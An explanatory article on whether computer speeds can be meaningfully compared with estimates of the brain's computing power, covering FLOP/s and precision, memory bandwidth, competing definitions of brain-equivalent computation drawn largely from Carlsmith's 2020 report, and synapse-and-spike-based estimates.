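# Comparing computer hardware with the brain as a measure of progress toward general AI

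## What a hardware comparison with the brain claims

A hardware comparison with the brain sets a computer's speed beside an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, usually with both in arithmetic operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts of machine intelligence on such comparisons, in books published in 1998 and 2005. The comparisons still appear in press releases and in arguments about how far off general AI is, meaning a system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. The brain figure is the less certain of the two, with published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

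A typical claim appears in *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built*, Western Sydney University's December 2023 announcement of a machine named DeepSouth. The machine would carry out 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, which the university said rivals the brain's own rate. The same announcement puts the brain at a billion billion mathematical operations a second, over 4,000 times as many. The two figures need not conflict, because a synaptic operation (one signal crossing one simulated connection between nerve cells) differs from a mathematical operation. But the university gave no conversion between them, so readers can't tell in what respect DeepSouth would equal a brain.

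Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used the larger figure in NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*. A reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" meant there and how anyone had measured it. Madhavan replied that researchers' estimates range from 10^15 to 10^18 and come from back-of-the-envelope calculations, so the figure was not a measurement. The neuroscientist Dean Burnett complained about this kind of talk after a news report that Meta planned an AI "more powerful than the human brain". In *This article is more powerful than the human brain* (Burnett, 2025), he objected that anything can be more powerful than anything else if the specifics don't matter.

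### Three claims in one sentence

The specifics begin with what the speaker is claiming, and "this machine matches the human brain" can mean at least three things.

A hardware comparison can mean that the machine does as much computing as a brain. This equivalence claim requires a unit for measuring the computing done by both.

A hardware comparison can mean that a machine has enough computing power to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. The most careful statement of this sufficiency claim is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10%. He added that his figures do not indicate the minimum needed, since the most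 efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

The comparison can also mean that general AI must be close, because the hardware is close to a brain estimate (a figure in operations per second said to equal, or be enough for, what a brain does). This is the progress claim, and it is usually the one people care about.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose that 10^14 signals pass between the nerve cells of some brain every second, and that a machine performs 10^14 additions per second. If one signal counts as one operation, the equivalence claim is true. Now suppose that working out what a signal does to the receiving cell takes 100 additions, and that the brain's tasks can't be done with less computation. The machine is then a hundred times too slow, and the sufficiency claim is false. If its owner buys 99 more machines, the sufficiency claim becomes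 true. But if nobody knows how to produce the software, and the owner uses all hundred machines to forecast the weather, general AI is no nearer.

In 2020, Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second is enough to match the brain. A chip costing about $10,000 could already perform about 10^14, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4×10^17. By his estimate, hardware with enough raw speed probably already existed. He warned that this did not mean AI systems as capable as the brain would arrive soon, because someone would still have to create them.

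### How to read a computer's speed

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. Multiplying 3.1×10^4 by 2.0×10^2 to get 6.2×10^6 is one FLOP. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the rate of computation rather than the amount. Journalists blur the two by writing "an exaflop" for a speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, "a petaflop" for 10^15 and "a teraflop" for 10^12.

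A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) used for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits because small rounding errors grow as the calculation proceeds. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, can work with far fewer because each result combines many inputs and, as Madhavan explained for NIST, the network as a whole compensates for imprecision in its parts. Using fewer bits per number lets a chip do more operations per second.

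Nvidia's Rubin is a current AI chip. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported in November that Google, Microsoft and Oracle already had racks of it running in their clouds. The speeds below are Nvidia's specifications for a single chip. The right-hand column divides them by 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

| Precision | One Rubin chip, FLOP/s | Multiple of 10^15 FLOP/s |
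|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 5×10^16 | 50 |
| 4-bit | 3.5×10^16 | 35 |
| 8-bit | 1.75×10^16 | 17.5 |
| 16-bit | 4×10^15 | 4 |
| 32-bit | 1.3×10^14 | 0.13 |
| 64-bit | 3.3×10^13 | 0.033 |

("Sparse" means that the figure counts operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero.) The same chip counts as fifty brains or a thirtieth of one, depending on the row, so anyone who wants a dramatic headline can choose the row that gives one.

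TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993, is the standard reference for their speed. LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in the November list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists several speeds for the machine. Its theoretical peak is 2.736×10^18 FLOP/s. It reached 2.198×10^18 on the benchmark that decides the ranking, which consists of solving a huge system of linear equations at 64-bit precision. It reached 7.92×10^18 on a test that also uses lower precisions, and 2.2×10^16, under 1% of the peak, on a test built to resemble data-heavy scientific work.

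Comparing speeds at different precisions is misleading here too. A rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips does 2.52×10^18 FLOP/s at 4 bits, which looks faster than LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the world. At 64 bits, the rack does 2.4×10^15 FLOP/s, about 1/900 of LineShine's measured speed.

Most new AI hardware never appears on the TOP500 list. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the two largest AI data centres hold the equivalent of about 2.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the two sites together can perform about 2×10^21 FLOP/s. This exceeds even the level that Carlsmith thought was unlikely to be needed for the brain's tasks.

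### Memory, bandwidth and the cost of training

Besides doing arithmetic quickly, a computer has to store the numbers it works on and deliver them to the arithmetic units in time. Memory bandwidth is the speed of that delivery, and LineShine performs poorly on data-heavy work largely because its memory bandwidth is limited.

The Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 19.2 terabytes per second from it. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the chip can read 9.6×10^12 numbers each second. If it uses each number for one multiplication and one addition and then discards it, it performs roughly 1.9×10^13 FLOP/s, or half a percent of its 16-bit speed. To run at full speed, it must use each number about 200 times before fetching the next. Companies that run large AI models get partway to full speed by processing many users' requests together. Carlsmith deliberately left this problem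 out of his estimates by assuming adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warned against using the estimates to judge which actual computers could do a brain's work.

Using an AI system also takes a different amount of computation from making one. Running compute (or inference compute) is the computation a finished system uses to do a task. Training compute is the total used to produce the system, mostly by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting it each time. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that classifies images. It takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. On a Rubin chip at full 16-bit speed, the classification would take 2.5 microseconds and the training about 42 minutes.

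An estimate of the brain's computing power is a rate, so it is natural to compare it with the rate at which a trained system runs. A laboratory could own a machine fast enough to run a system equal to the brain and still be unable to afford to train it. Training takes far more computation than a single use in all AI systems, including small, older ones such as ResNet-152, though the ratio varies greatly.

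### The brain's parts and their numbers

The comparison focuses on neurons, the brain cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage, and if it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon.

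The axon's endings meet other cells at synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell affects another. At most synapses, a narrow gap separates the two cells. When a spike arrives, it can cause the sending cell to release chemicals into the gap, which bind to the receiving cell and slightly change its voltage. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most brain estimates count these events.

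Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving cell and in whether they encourage or discourage firing. Neuroscientists often sum this up in one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. The weights change with use, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes. Artificial neural networks borrow the idea: a weight is a stored number, which the program multiplies by an incoming signal before adding up the results, so each connection takes one multiplication and one addition. This likeness is a reason to count a spike through a synapse as one or two FLOPs, but real neurons also signal in ways the simple picture omits, including chemicals that spread through whole brain regions and direct electrical links between cells. The computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio called artificial neurons "caricatures of biological neurons" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain,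 and That’s OK*.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that the evidence doesn't support such an exact figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. This hardly matters for a hardware comparison, because the range spans less than a factor of two, while other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

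The number of synapses is one of those other inputs. Nobody has counted them all, so researchers multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. With 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, the total is about 10^14 to 10^15, the range that most writers use. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because every synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving is right only if the average includes both the synapses where a neuron sends signals and those where it receives them.

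A program that stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes of memory. That would take about 350 Rubin chips, although a single one has four times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of a large brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A program that does the brain's tasks in some other way might not need to store a number for each synapse.

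Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that the brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a light bulb uses. One reason it uses so little is that a synapse both stores its strength and acts on the signal, so the brain avoids much of the movement of data between memory and processor that uses so much energy in chips. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, about two million times as much as the brain. Power is the only quantity in these comparisons that has the same unit on both sides without any argument about what to count, but power use doesn't measure what a system can do.

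### The dispute and the order of checks

People who use hardware comparisons argue that even a rough estimate of the brain's computing power shows about how much computing general AI needs, so machines that approach the estimate are evidence of progress. Critics reply that brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, and that machines may achieve the same results in a different way and with a different amount of computing, just as an albatross and a Boeing 747 both fly but do so differently.

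Someone who compares a machine with the brain may be claiming that the machine equals a brain, that it would be enough for a brain's tasks, or that general AI is near. A claim of equality needs to specify what is equal. Assessing the comparison then requires knowing where the brain estimate came from and what its maker counted. For the machine, it requires knowing the precision, whether the speed is a theoretical peak or a measured result, and whether memory and bandwidth could keep up. A figure for running a system should not be used as if it covered training one. The comparison also needs evidence that somebody can turn the hardware into the abilities in question, which most announcements of a machine to match the brain do not offer.

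## Deciding what "equal to the brain" means

Few people who give a speed for the brain in FLOP/s explain what they mean by it. When Carlsmith began his 2020 study, he assumed that researchers shared a clear understanding of such figures that he hadn't come across, but he came to think this much less likely. He found several different meanings in use, similar enough that a writer can switch between them without noticing. Moravec and Kurzweil didn't make clear which they meant, though some of Moravec's wording suggests that he meant the computing power needed to do what a human mind does.

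Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difficulty. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge across its river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. The only example to study is an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge is brick and the townspeople count 100,000 bricks in it, then 100,000 are enough, though a better design might need only 60,000. If the old bridge is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of each steel part, and they may again arrive at a number that is enough. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge equals has no answer until someone specifies the measure, because matching its weight, its cost or the traffic it carries would take different numbers of bricks.

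A second version of the analogy applies to estimates based on a resource the brain uses, such as energy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge took no more than 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, it has at most 100,000 bricks, so 100,000 are enough to copy it. This inference fails if the bridge is steel, because a beam that does the work of one brick might need only a tenth of a pound of mortar. The bridge could then contain a million beams, and copying it in brick could take a million bricks.

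### Testing a definition on a real chip

Carlsmith asks much the same questions about every meaning of "the brain's FLOP/s". He asks whether it picks out one number, whether that number depends on an arbitrary choice, whether the same method would give the right answer for a real chip, and whether the number helps anyone judge when AI will match people. He also asks whether the published estimates are estimates of the quantity that meaning defines.

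The idea of testing a definition on a chip came from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and is recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. Christiano reasoned that a method for assigning FLOP/s to brains should also give the right figure for a machine that actually performs FLOPs. Carlsmith tries this on Nvidia's V100, which does about 10^14 FLOP/s. The chip has about 2×10^10 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times too high.

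Estimating the brain's computing power by counting its synapses and allowing one FLOP for each signal is a similar approach. Nobody knows whether a synapse corresponds to a transistor, a whole arithmetic unit or nothing in a chip, so nobody knows how far off the estimate is. It could also be too low if processes smaller than a synapse matter.

### Enough for the tasks, by any method

In the broadest sense, computing power equal to the brain's is the least that could do everything a brain can do, by any method. Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs, so the system doesn't have to be conscious or work like a person. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, about as well as the average reviewer.

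Given a list of tasks and a standard for doing them, this definition gives a single, fairly non-arbitrary number. But studying brains won't reveal that number, just as counting the old bridge's bricks won't reveal the smallest possible bridge. The definition can also give the wrong answer for a chip. If a V100 performing 10^14 FLOP/s is running a wasteful program, and a better program could do the same job with a hundredth of the arithmetic, this method would rate the chip at 10^12 FLOP/s.

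Knowing the minimum computing power a task requires is also little help in predicting when a machine will do it. No machine will do the task before that much computing power is available. Once it is, as Carlsmith puts it, you would know that superintelligent aliens could do the task on your computer, which gives you very little idea of when humans will get a computer to do it.

Christiano was more optimistic about learning the minimum from the brain. People can do an enormous range of tasks, and he expected that for at least one of them, on at least some inputs, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses a large share of the brain's resources. He compared the brain with a computer from the 1960s. Much of the computer's software was probably poor, but some programs, such as those for sorting lists, were probably close to the best possible. He also pointed to the problem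 of whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts for n variables. Programmers can do far better on many formulas, but most computer scientists think that no method is much faster than trying every combination on the hardest ones.

If he is right, a machine that matched the brain on every task would need roughly as much computing as the brain, and it would hardly matter whether the machine also had to resemble a brain. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Even if it holds, the task that requires the most computing might be one that few people want an AI system to do. For example, a near-optimal method for keeping balance on rough ground would raise the estimate for "everything a brain can do", but a system for writing software might still need less.

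### Enough while resembling the brain

Another option is to require that the system work somewhat like the brain. This makes neuroscience more directly relevant and the theoretical limits of programming less important. Evolution found the brain's way of working, which also gives some reason to hope that engineers could find something similar. However, it is hard to say how much similarity to require.

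Requiring a simulation of every molecule is surely too strict. At the other extreme, Christiano imagined a program that divides its work between two halves, as the brain's hemispheres do, but uses the most efficient method possible within each half, however unlike a brain. That program resembles the brain in one respect, but the computing power it needs still depends almost entirely on how efficient a program can be. Between these extremes, a modeller could require neuron-like units, the brain's wiring and realistic firing rates, but leave out ion channels (pores in the cell membrane that let charged particles through). A precise enough list of requirements gives a definite figure for the computing power needed, but different lists give different figures, and Carlsmith could find no principled reason to prefer one.

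He still uses such a list. His appendix ends with probabilities for how much computing power a model would need if it had a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. The median is around 10^15 FLOP/s. He admits that this standard is somewhat arbitrary and vague, and says the probabilities do not describe what is "equivalent" to the brain. His figure for what is probably enough by any method is also 10^15 FLOP/s, so a writer who quotes "Carlsmith's figure for the brain" could mean either.

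### Marr's levels and the 6502

The neuroscientist David Marr seems to offer a way out. In 1982 he distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information:

- The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, and why.
- The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other.
- The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps.

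For the sum 27 + 35, the problem at the computational level is to find the total. One algorithm adds the columns and carries the one, and another counts up from 27. A person can implement either algorithm with a pencil or with pebbles. If the brain has an algorithm in this sense, the FLOP/s needed to run it would be a natural figure for the brain's computing power, and nobody would have to choose which biological details to copy.

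Carlsmith's reply uses the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Suppose someone is playing *Donkey Kong* on it, and we want to know how much computing it would take to play the game "the way the 6502 does". The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains an adder, which is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. When the chip adds two 8-bit numbers, it therefore performs one addition, but also eight one-bit additions and, in a common textbook design with nine gates per one-bit adder, 72 gate operations. With three transistors per gate, 216 transistors take part. All of these descriptions are correct, and all of them except perhaps the last could be called the algorithm.

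Counting the operations of a physical object that works at many levels at once is harder than counting those of a written algorithm, because it is much less clear which algorithm to count. This is true even when engineers understand every level, as they do here. Marr's scheme separates the algorithm from the hardware, but there are several levels of algorithm between the top-level one and the hardware.

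Choosing the lowest level doesn't help. Nobody can say whether the brain's ion channels lie above or below it, and on a real chip the rule means counting transistors again. Carlsmith mentions a simulation of the 6502's transistors that ran at a thousandth of the original chip's speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster, an overhead of about a millionfold. Choosing the highest level makes the estimate too low, because it allows shortcuts like Christiano's two efficient hemispheres and leaves out any work that a V100 does wastefully at a lower level.

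### What neuroscience found in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether enough data about a system's parts could reveal the right level by studying the 6502 microprocessor as if it were a brain. An earlier team had photographed the silicon of several chips and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used this map to run a simulation that gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Nobody has comparable data for a brain. As the chip's "behaviours", they used the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

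The first analysis used the chip's wiring. A program that sorts neurons into types by their connections sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

Jonas and Kording next disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Neuroscientists often use the same approach, inferring what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can't do without it. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and nearly half of the transistors made no difference. Another 186 each stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, that one game's start-up happened to depend on, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

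They also recorded the transistors' activity. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a neuron in the visual system might respond to light, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Averaged over a region, the switching showed rhythms resembling brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which found some real connections and missed others. They then reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. A few of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but knowing about these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

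Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure, but not the hierarchy of adders, registers and other parts that engineering students learn. They warned against generalising too freely, since brains evolved, work in parallel and use cells with far more inputs than a transistor has. They had also studied only the start-up of games, and experiments that isolated a single operation might have shown more. But they saw little reason to expect these methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

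The experiment shows that people can have complete data on a system's parts and still miss the description they want. It can't show that no such description exists, because the 6502 has a well-understood hierarchy. A brain estimate that counts synapses relies on much poorer data and on a guess that synapses are the right parts to count. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a Stanford University commentary on the study, adds that we don't know whether a hierarchy of modules can summarize a brain as it does a chip.

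### Whether one description is privileged

An argument for a privileged description of the brain could start from how engineers build chips. In a digital transistor, it matters only whether the voltage is above or below a threshold, and designers work hard to stop other physical fluctuations from interfering. A description of what the chip computes can therefore leave out everything finer than on and off. If brains had a similar cut-off, we would at least know which biological details to ignore.

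The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that they do. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, she contrasts this shielding with the brain, which uses its own biochemistry to compute efficiently. She doesn't think any one description of the brain's computations is privileged. In her view, one must specify which outputs a model should produce from which inputs, and how, before asking what details it needs. Even in a chip, the cut-off doesn't give the right number of FLOP/s, because an investigator who applied it would still be counting transistors.

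Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, agrees that no model or level of detail is privileged. His SPAUN model has about six and a half million simulated neurons and can do various perception, pattern recognition and movement tasks. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*, he also thinks that neurons about as detailed as SPAUN's, perhaps with some extra processing in their dendrites, would be enough to reproduce human cognitive performance if he could scale the model up to a whole brain. Nobody is close to testing that. The two views are compatible, because a certain level of detail can be enough to reproduce human performance even if the brain has no one true algorithm.

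The closest thing to a general rule in Carlsmith's appendix comes from Nick Beckstead, who advised him on the study. Beckstead suggested that every state of the algorithm should correspond to a state of the brain, and that the algorithm should move between its states as the brain moves between the corresponding ones. This rule excludes the two efficient hemispheres because their internal steps would match nothing in a brain.

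Suppose a device multiplies 6 by 4 by adding sixes, passing through 6, 12, 18 and 24. A program that adds fours instead passes through 4 and 8, which the device never holds, so it fails the rule. A program that multiplies in one step may pass if multiplication counts as a basic operation, because there are then no intermediate states to compare. If multiplication isn't basic, the steps inside it have to match too. Carlsmith worries about this dependence on what counts as basic, and he suspects that the rule would demand too exact a copy to give the right figure for a chip. But he thinks something like it might work.

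### Systems that people could find

Forecasters need to know what AI systems people will be able to make, whether or not those systems resemble a brain. Carlsmith therefore considers the computing power required by a system that some specified process could find, such as human research with certain resources, training of the kind that AI companies use today, or a search like evolution. He also considers an imaginary engineer exactly as good as evolution, but this idea is hard to define and neuroscientists rarely think in such terms.

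Of these, he prefers the FLOP/s used by the first artificial systems that can do the brain's tasks. If anyone succeeds in building them, there will be one such figure, it won't be arbitrary, and it will bear directly on when AI will match people. But estimating it in advance requires answers about research methods, data and training as well as brains. Christiano's chip test hardly applies, because this figure isn't meant to measure the brain's capacity. The first system could use a thousand times more computing than the brain does, by any definition, because its makers hadn't learned how to use less.

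### Treating the brain as a computer

The remaining approach is to measure the brain as one would a computer, such as by counting the operations it performs per second. But "operation" has no general meaning, so the count depends on which step an analyst treats as basic. For example, a brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses. An analyst who counts spikes has to explain why they chose those events.

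Asking how many FLOPs the brain performs may still require deciding how closely to copy the brain, even though the question looks more precise. A synapse might literally add something by changing the receiving cell's voltage, but other brain processes may not correspond to any single piece of arithmetic. For those, the analyst has to ask how many FLOPs would reproduce the process, and the answer depends on how close the copy must be. A literal count can fail even for a computer, because a processor with no floating-point circuits, such as the 6502, would be counted as performing zero FLOP/s.

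Carlsmith's most promising idea is to measure a machine by the hardest work it could do. If a perfectly skilled programmer could give a computer any useful task, the computer's capacity would be the number of FLOP/s that another machine would need to match it on every such task. For a V100 this gives the right answer, 10^14 FLOP/s, because even a perfect programmer can't get more arithmetic than that out of the chip.

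To apply this to a brain, we have to define what it means to program one. If it means teaching, the brain's own ways of learning limit the result. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one operation, so what a person can learn to do may be a poor guide to what the tissue could do. If programming can include changing cells directly, the definition must limit those changes, because otherwise the programmer could turn the brain into a different device. Carlsmith thinks such a limit could be set but did not try to set one. The resulting figure might also far exceed what ordinary human tasks require, which would make it unhelpful for forecasting even if it measured capacity well.

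Carlsmith's own summary chart lists advantages and disadvantages, and he finds none of the options particularly satisfying. Here is how they fare on the tests:

| Meaning of the brain's FLOP/s | One number? | Free of arbitrary choices? | Right for a real chip? | Bears on when AI will arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least needed for the brain's tasks | Yes, but unknown | Mostly | Not if its program is wasteful | Weakly |
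| Least needed while resembling the brain | Only once someone specifies the resemblance | No | Often too high or too low | Indirectly |
| Used by the first system people build for the tasks | Yes, once it exists | Yes | Not intended as a measure of capacity | Directly |
| Operations the brain performs | Only once someone picks an operation | No | Depends on the operation | Little |
| Needed for the hardest work a brain could be programmed to do | Only once someone defines programming | Partly | Yes | Weakly |

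### Choosing by the question

What "equal to the brain" should mean depends on the question being asked. To find out whether a machine could in principle do the brain's tasks, an estimate of the computing required only has to be high enough. It needn't be the minimum or assume a method like the brain's. An estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain should specify what the simulation must reproduce and how accurately. A forecast of when general AI will arrive should be based on the computing that the first successful system people build will use. For comparing raw capacity, as one would with two chips, the best candidate is the most demanding work each could be programmed to do, although nobody has yet defined that for a brain.

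DeepSouth's rate of synaptic operations is a reasonable figure to use when asking about brain simulation, though what its simulated synapses leave out also matters. Anyone using the same figure to forecast AI would have to show that the first system to do the brain's tasks will need about that much computing.

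## How brain estimates are made, and why they differ so much

Nobody has measured the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. People estimate it by multiplying a few quantities, some measured and some guessed, and a different guess can change the answer a thousandfold. Most count signals in the brain and assign a number of FLOPs to each one. Others take a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scale up the computation the program uses to the whole brain. Estimates can also start from the brain's energy supply or the amount of traffic between its neurons.

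### Counting spikes through synapses

The most common method multiplies three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how many spikes reach an average synapse each second, and how many operations it takes to reproduce one spike's effect there. Carlsmith lists nine works published between 1989 and 2017 that use some version of this method. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second.

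Two of the nine lie at opposite ends of that range. In 1996 Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, assumed 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each and ten spikes per second. He counted each spike as one bit, which gave 10^14 bits per second, then divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers worked on 64 bits at a time, and got about 10^12. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes per second and five bits per spike. He counted each bit as an operation and got about 10^17. Before rounding, the two results differ by a factor of 160,000. The assumptions about neurons, synapses and firing rates account for a factor of 500, and the remaining factor of 320 comes from how the two men converted spikes into operations.

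Carlsmith's own version uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many earlier writers assumed about 100 spikes per second. Recordings from living animals mostly show rates below 10, and even those may be too high, because the usual methods tend to pick up the busiest cells. The brain's energy supply sets a tighter limit. A neuron has to pump ions back across its membrane after every spike, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes per second on average. Using assumptions that all tended to understate the energy per spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

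The amount of computation needed to simulate a single spike is less certain. In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synaptic weight. A program then needs one addition and no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition needn't be very precise. Estimates of the information in a synapse's strength range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

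Real synapses are messier than this. An arriving spike often fails to release any signalling chemical, and the chance of release varies from under 10% to over 90% between synapses. When the signal does get across, its effect on the receiving cell builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs per spike for that rise and fall. Carlsmith takes 100 FLOPs as his upper figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for things he may have missed. The ends of his range are then:

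- 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10^17 FLOP/s

This calculation counts no computation for a synapse between spikes. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. That requires 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, a figure that must still be multiplied by the number of operations per update. Carlsmith thinks simulations make the updates between spikes for engineering reasons and that the brain's tasks don't require them, but he acknowledges that if he is wrong, his estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude.

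### The cost of deciding when to fire

A neuron also combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't. With at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, this step looks cheap enough to ignore. But a program may have to recompute the neuron's state every millisecond, a thousand or more times as often as an average synapse receives a spike, and that makes up for the smaller number of neurons. The cost then depends on the model of a neuron. These are Carlsmith's figures for a brain of 10^11 neurons:

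| Model of a neuron | Cost per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, a unit common in AI systems | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 FLOPs per ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 120 FLOPs per 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network that imitates one cortical cell | about 10^7 FLOPs per ms | about 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of that cell | perhaps 10^10 FLOPs per ms | perhaps 10^24 |

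A ReLU outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how the ion channels in a neuron's membrane open and close. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two equations but reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons.

Carlsmith thinks that Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require, so he uses 10^17 as his upper figure for firing and 10^13 as his lower one. Part of his evidence is that simpler models have predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, a common type in the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body in a dish, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do.

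A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives gives similarly mixed evidence. It maintains the rhythms that move the stomach muscles, and models with one set of Hodgkin–Huxley equations per neuron reproduce those rhythms well. But a model can match the rhythms and still miss part of what the circuit does. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological machinery also lets it switch smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do.

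### Dendrites, and one neuron as a deep network

Dendrites are the main reason to suspect that these models are too simple. Some produce small spikes of their own, and two inputs that arrive together on one branch can have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why modeling this might still take little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs, and passing the total through a curve that decides the output takes perhaps 10 more. If the inputs are instead split among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own curve before the cell body combines the results. The total rises from 1,010 FLOPs to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more such steps than there are inputs, so the total can rise about elevenfold at most.

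The argument's weakness is that it counts computation for every input at every time step. Carlsmith's synapse estimate counts it only when a spike arrives, which is far less often. If a hundred branches each need updating every millisecond, they could raise that smaller total a hundredfold.

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues produced evidence for a high estimate. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell and trained artificial neural networks to predict its behavior. A seven-layer network with 128 channels per layer predicted the cell's spikes to the millisecond and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in its voltage. When the team removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors, whose effects last a long time and depend on the cell's voltage.

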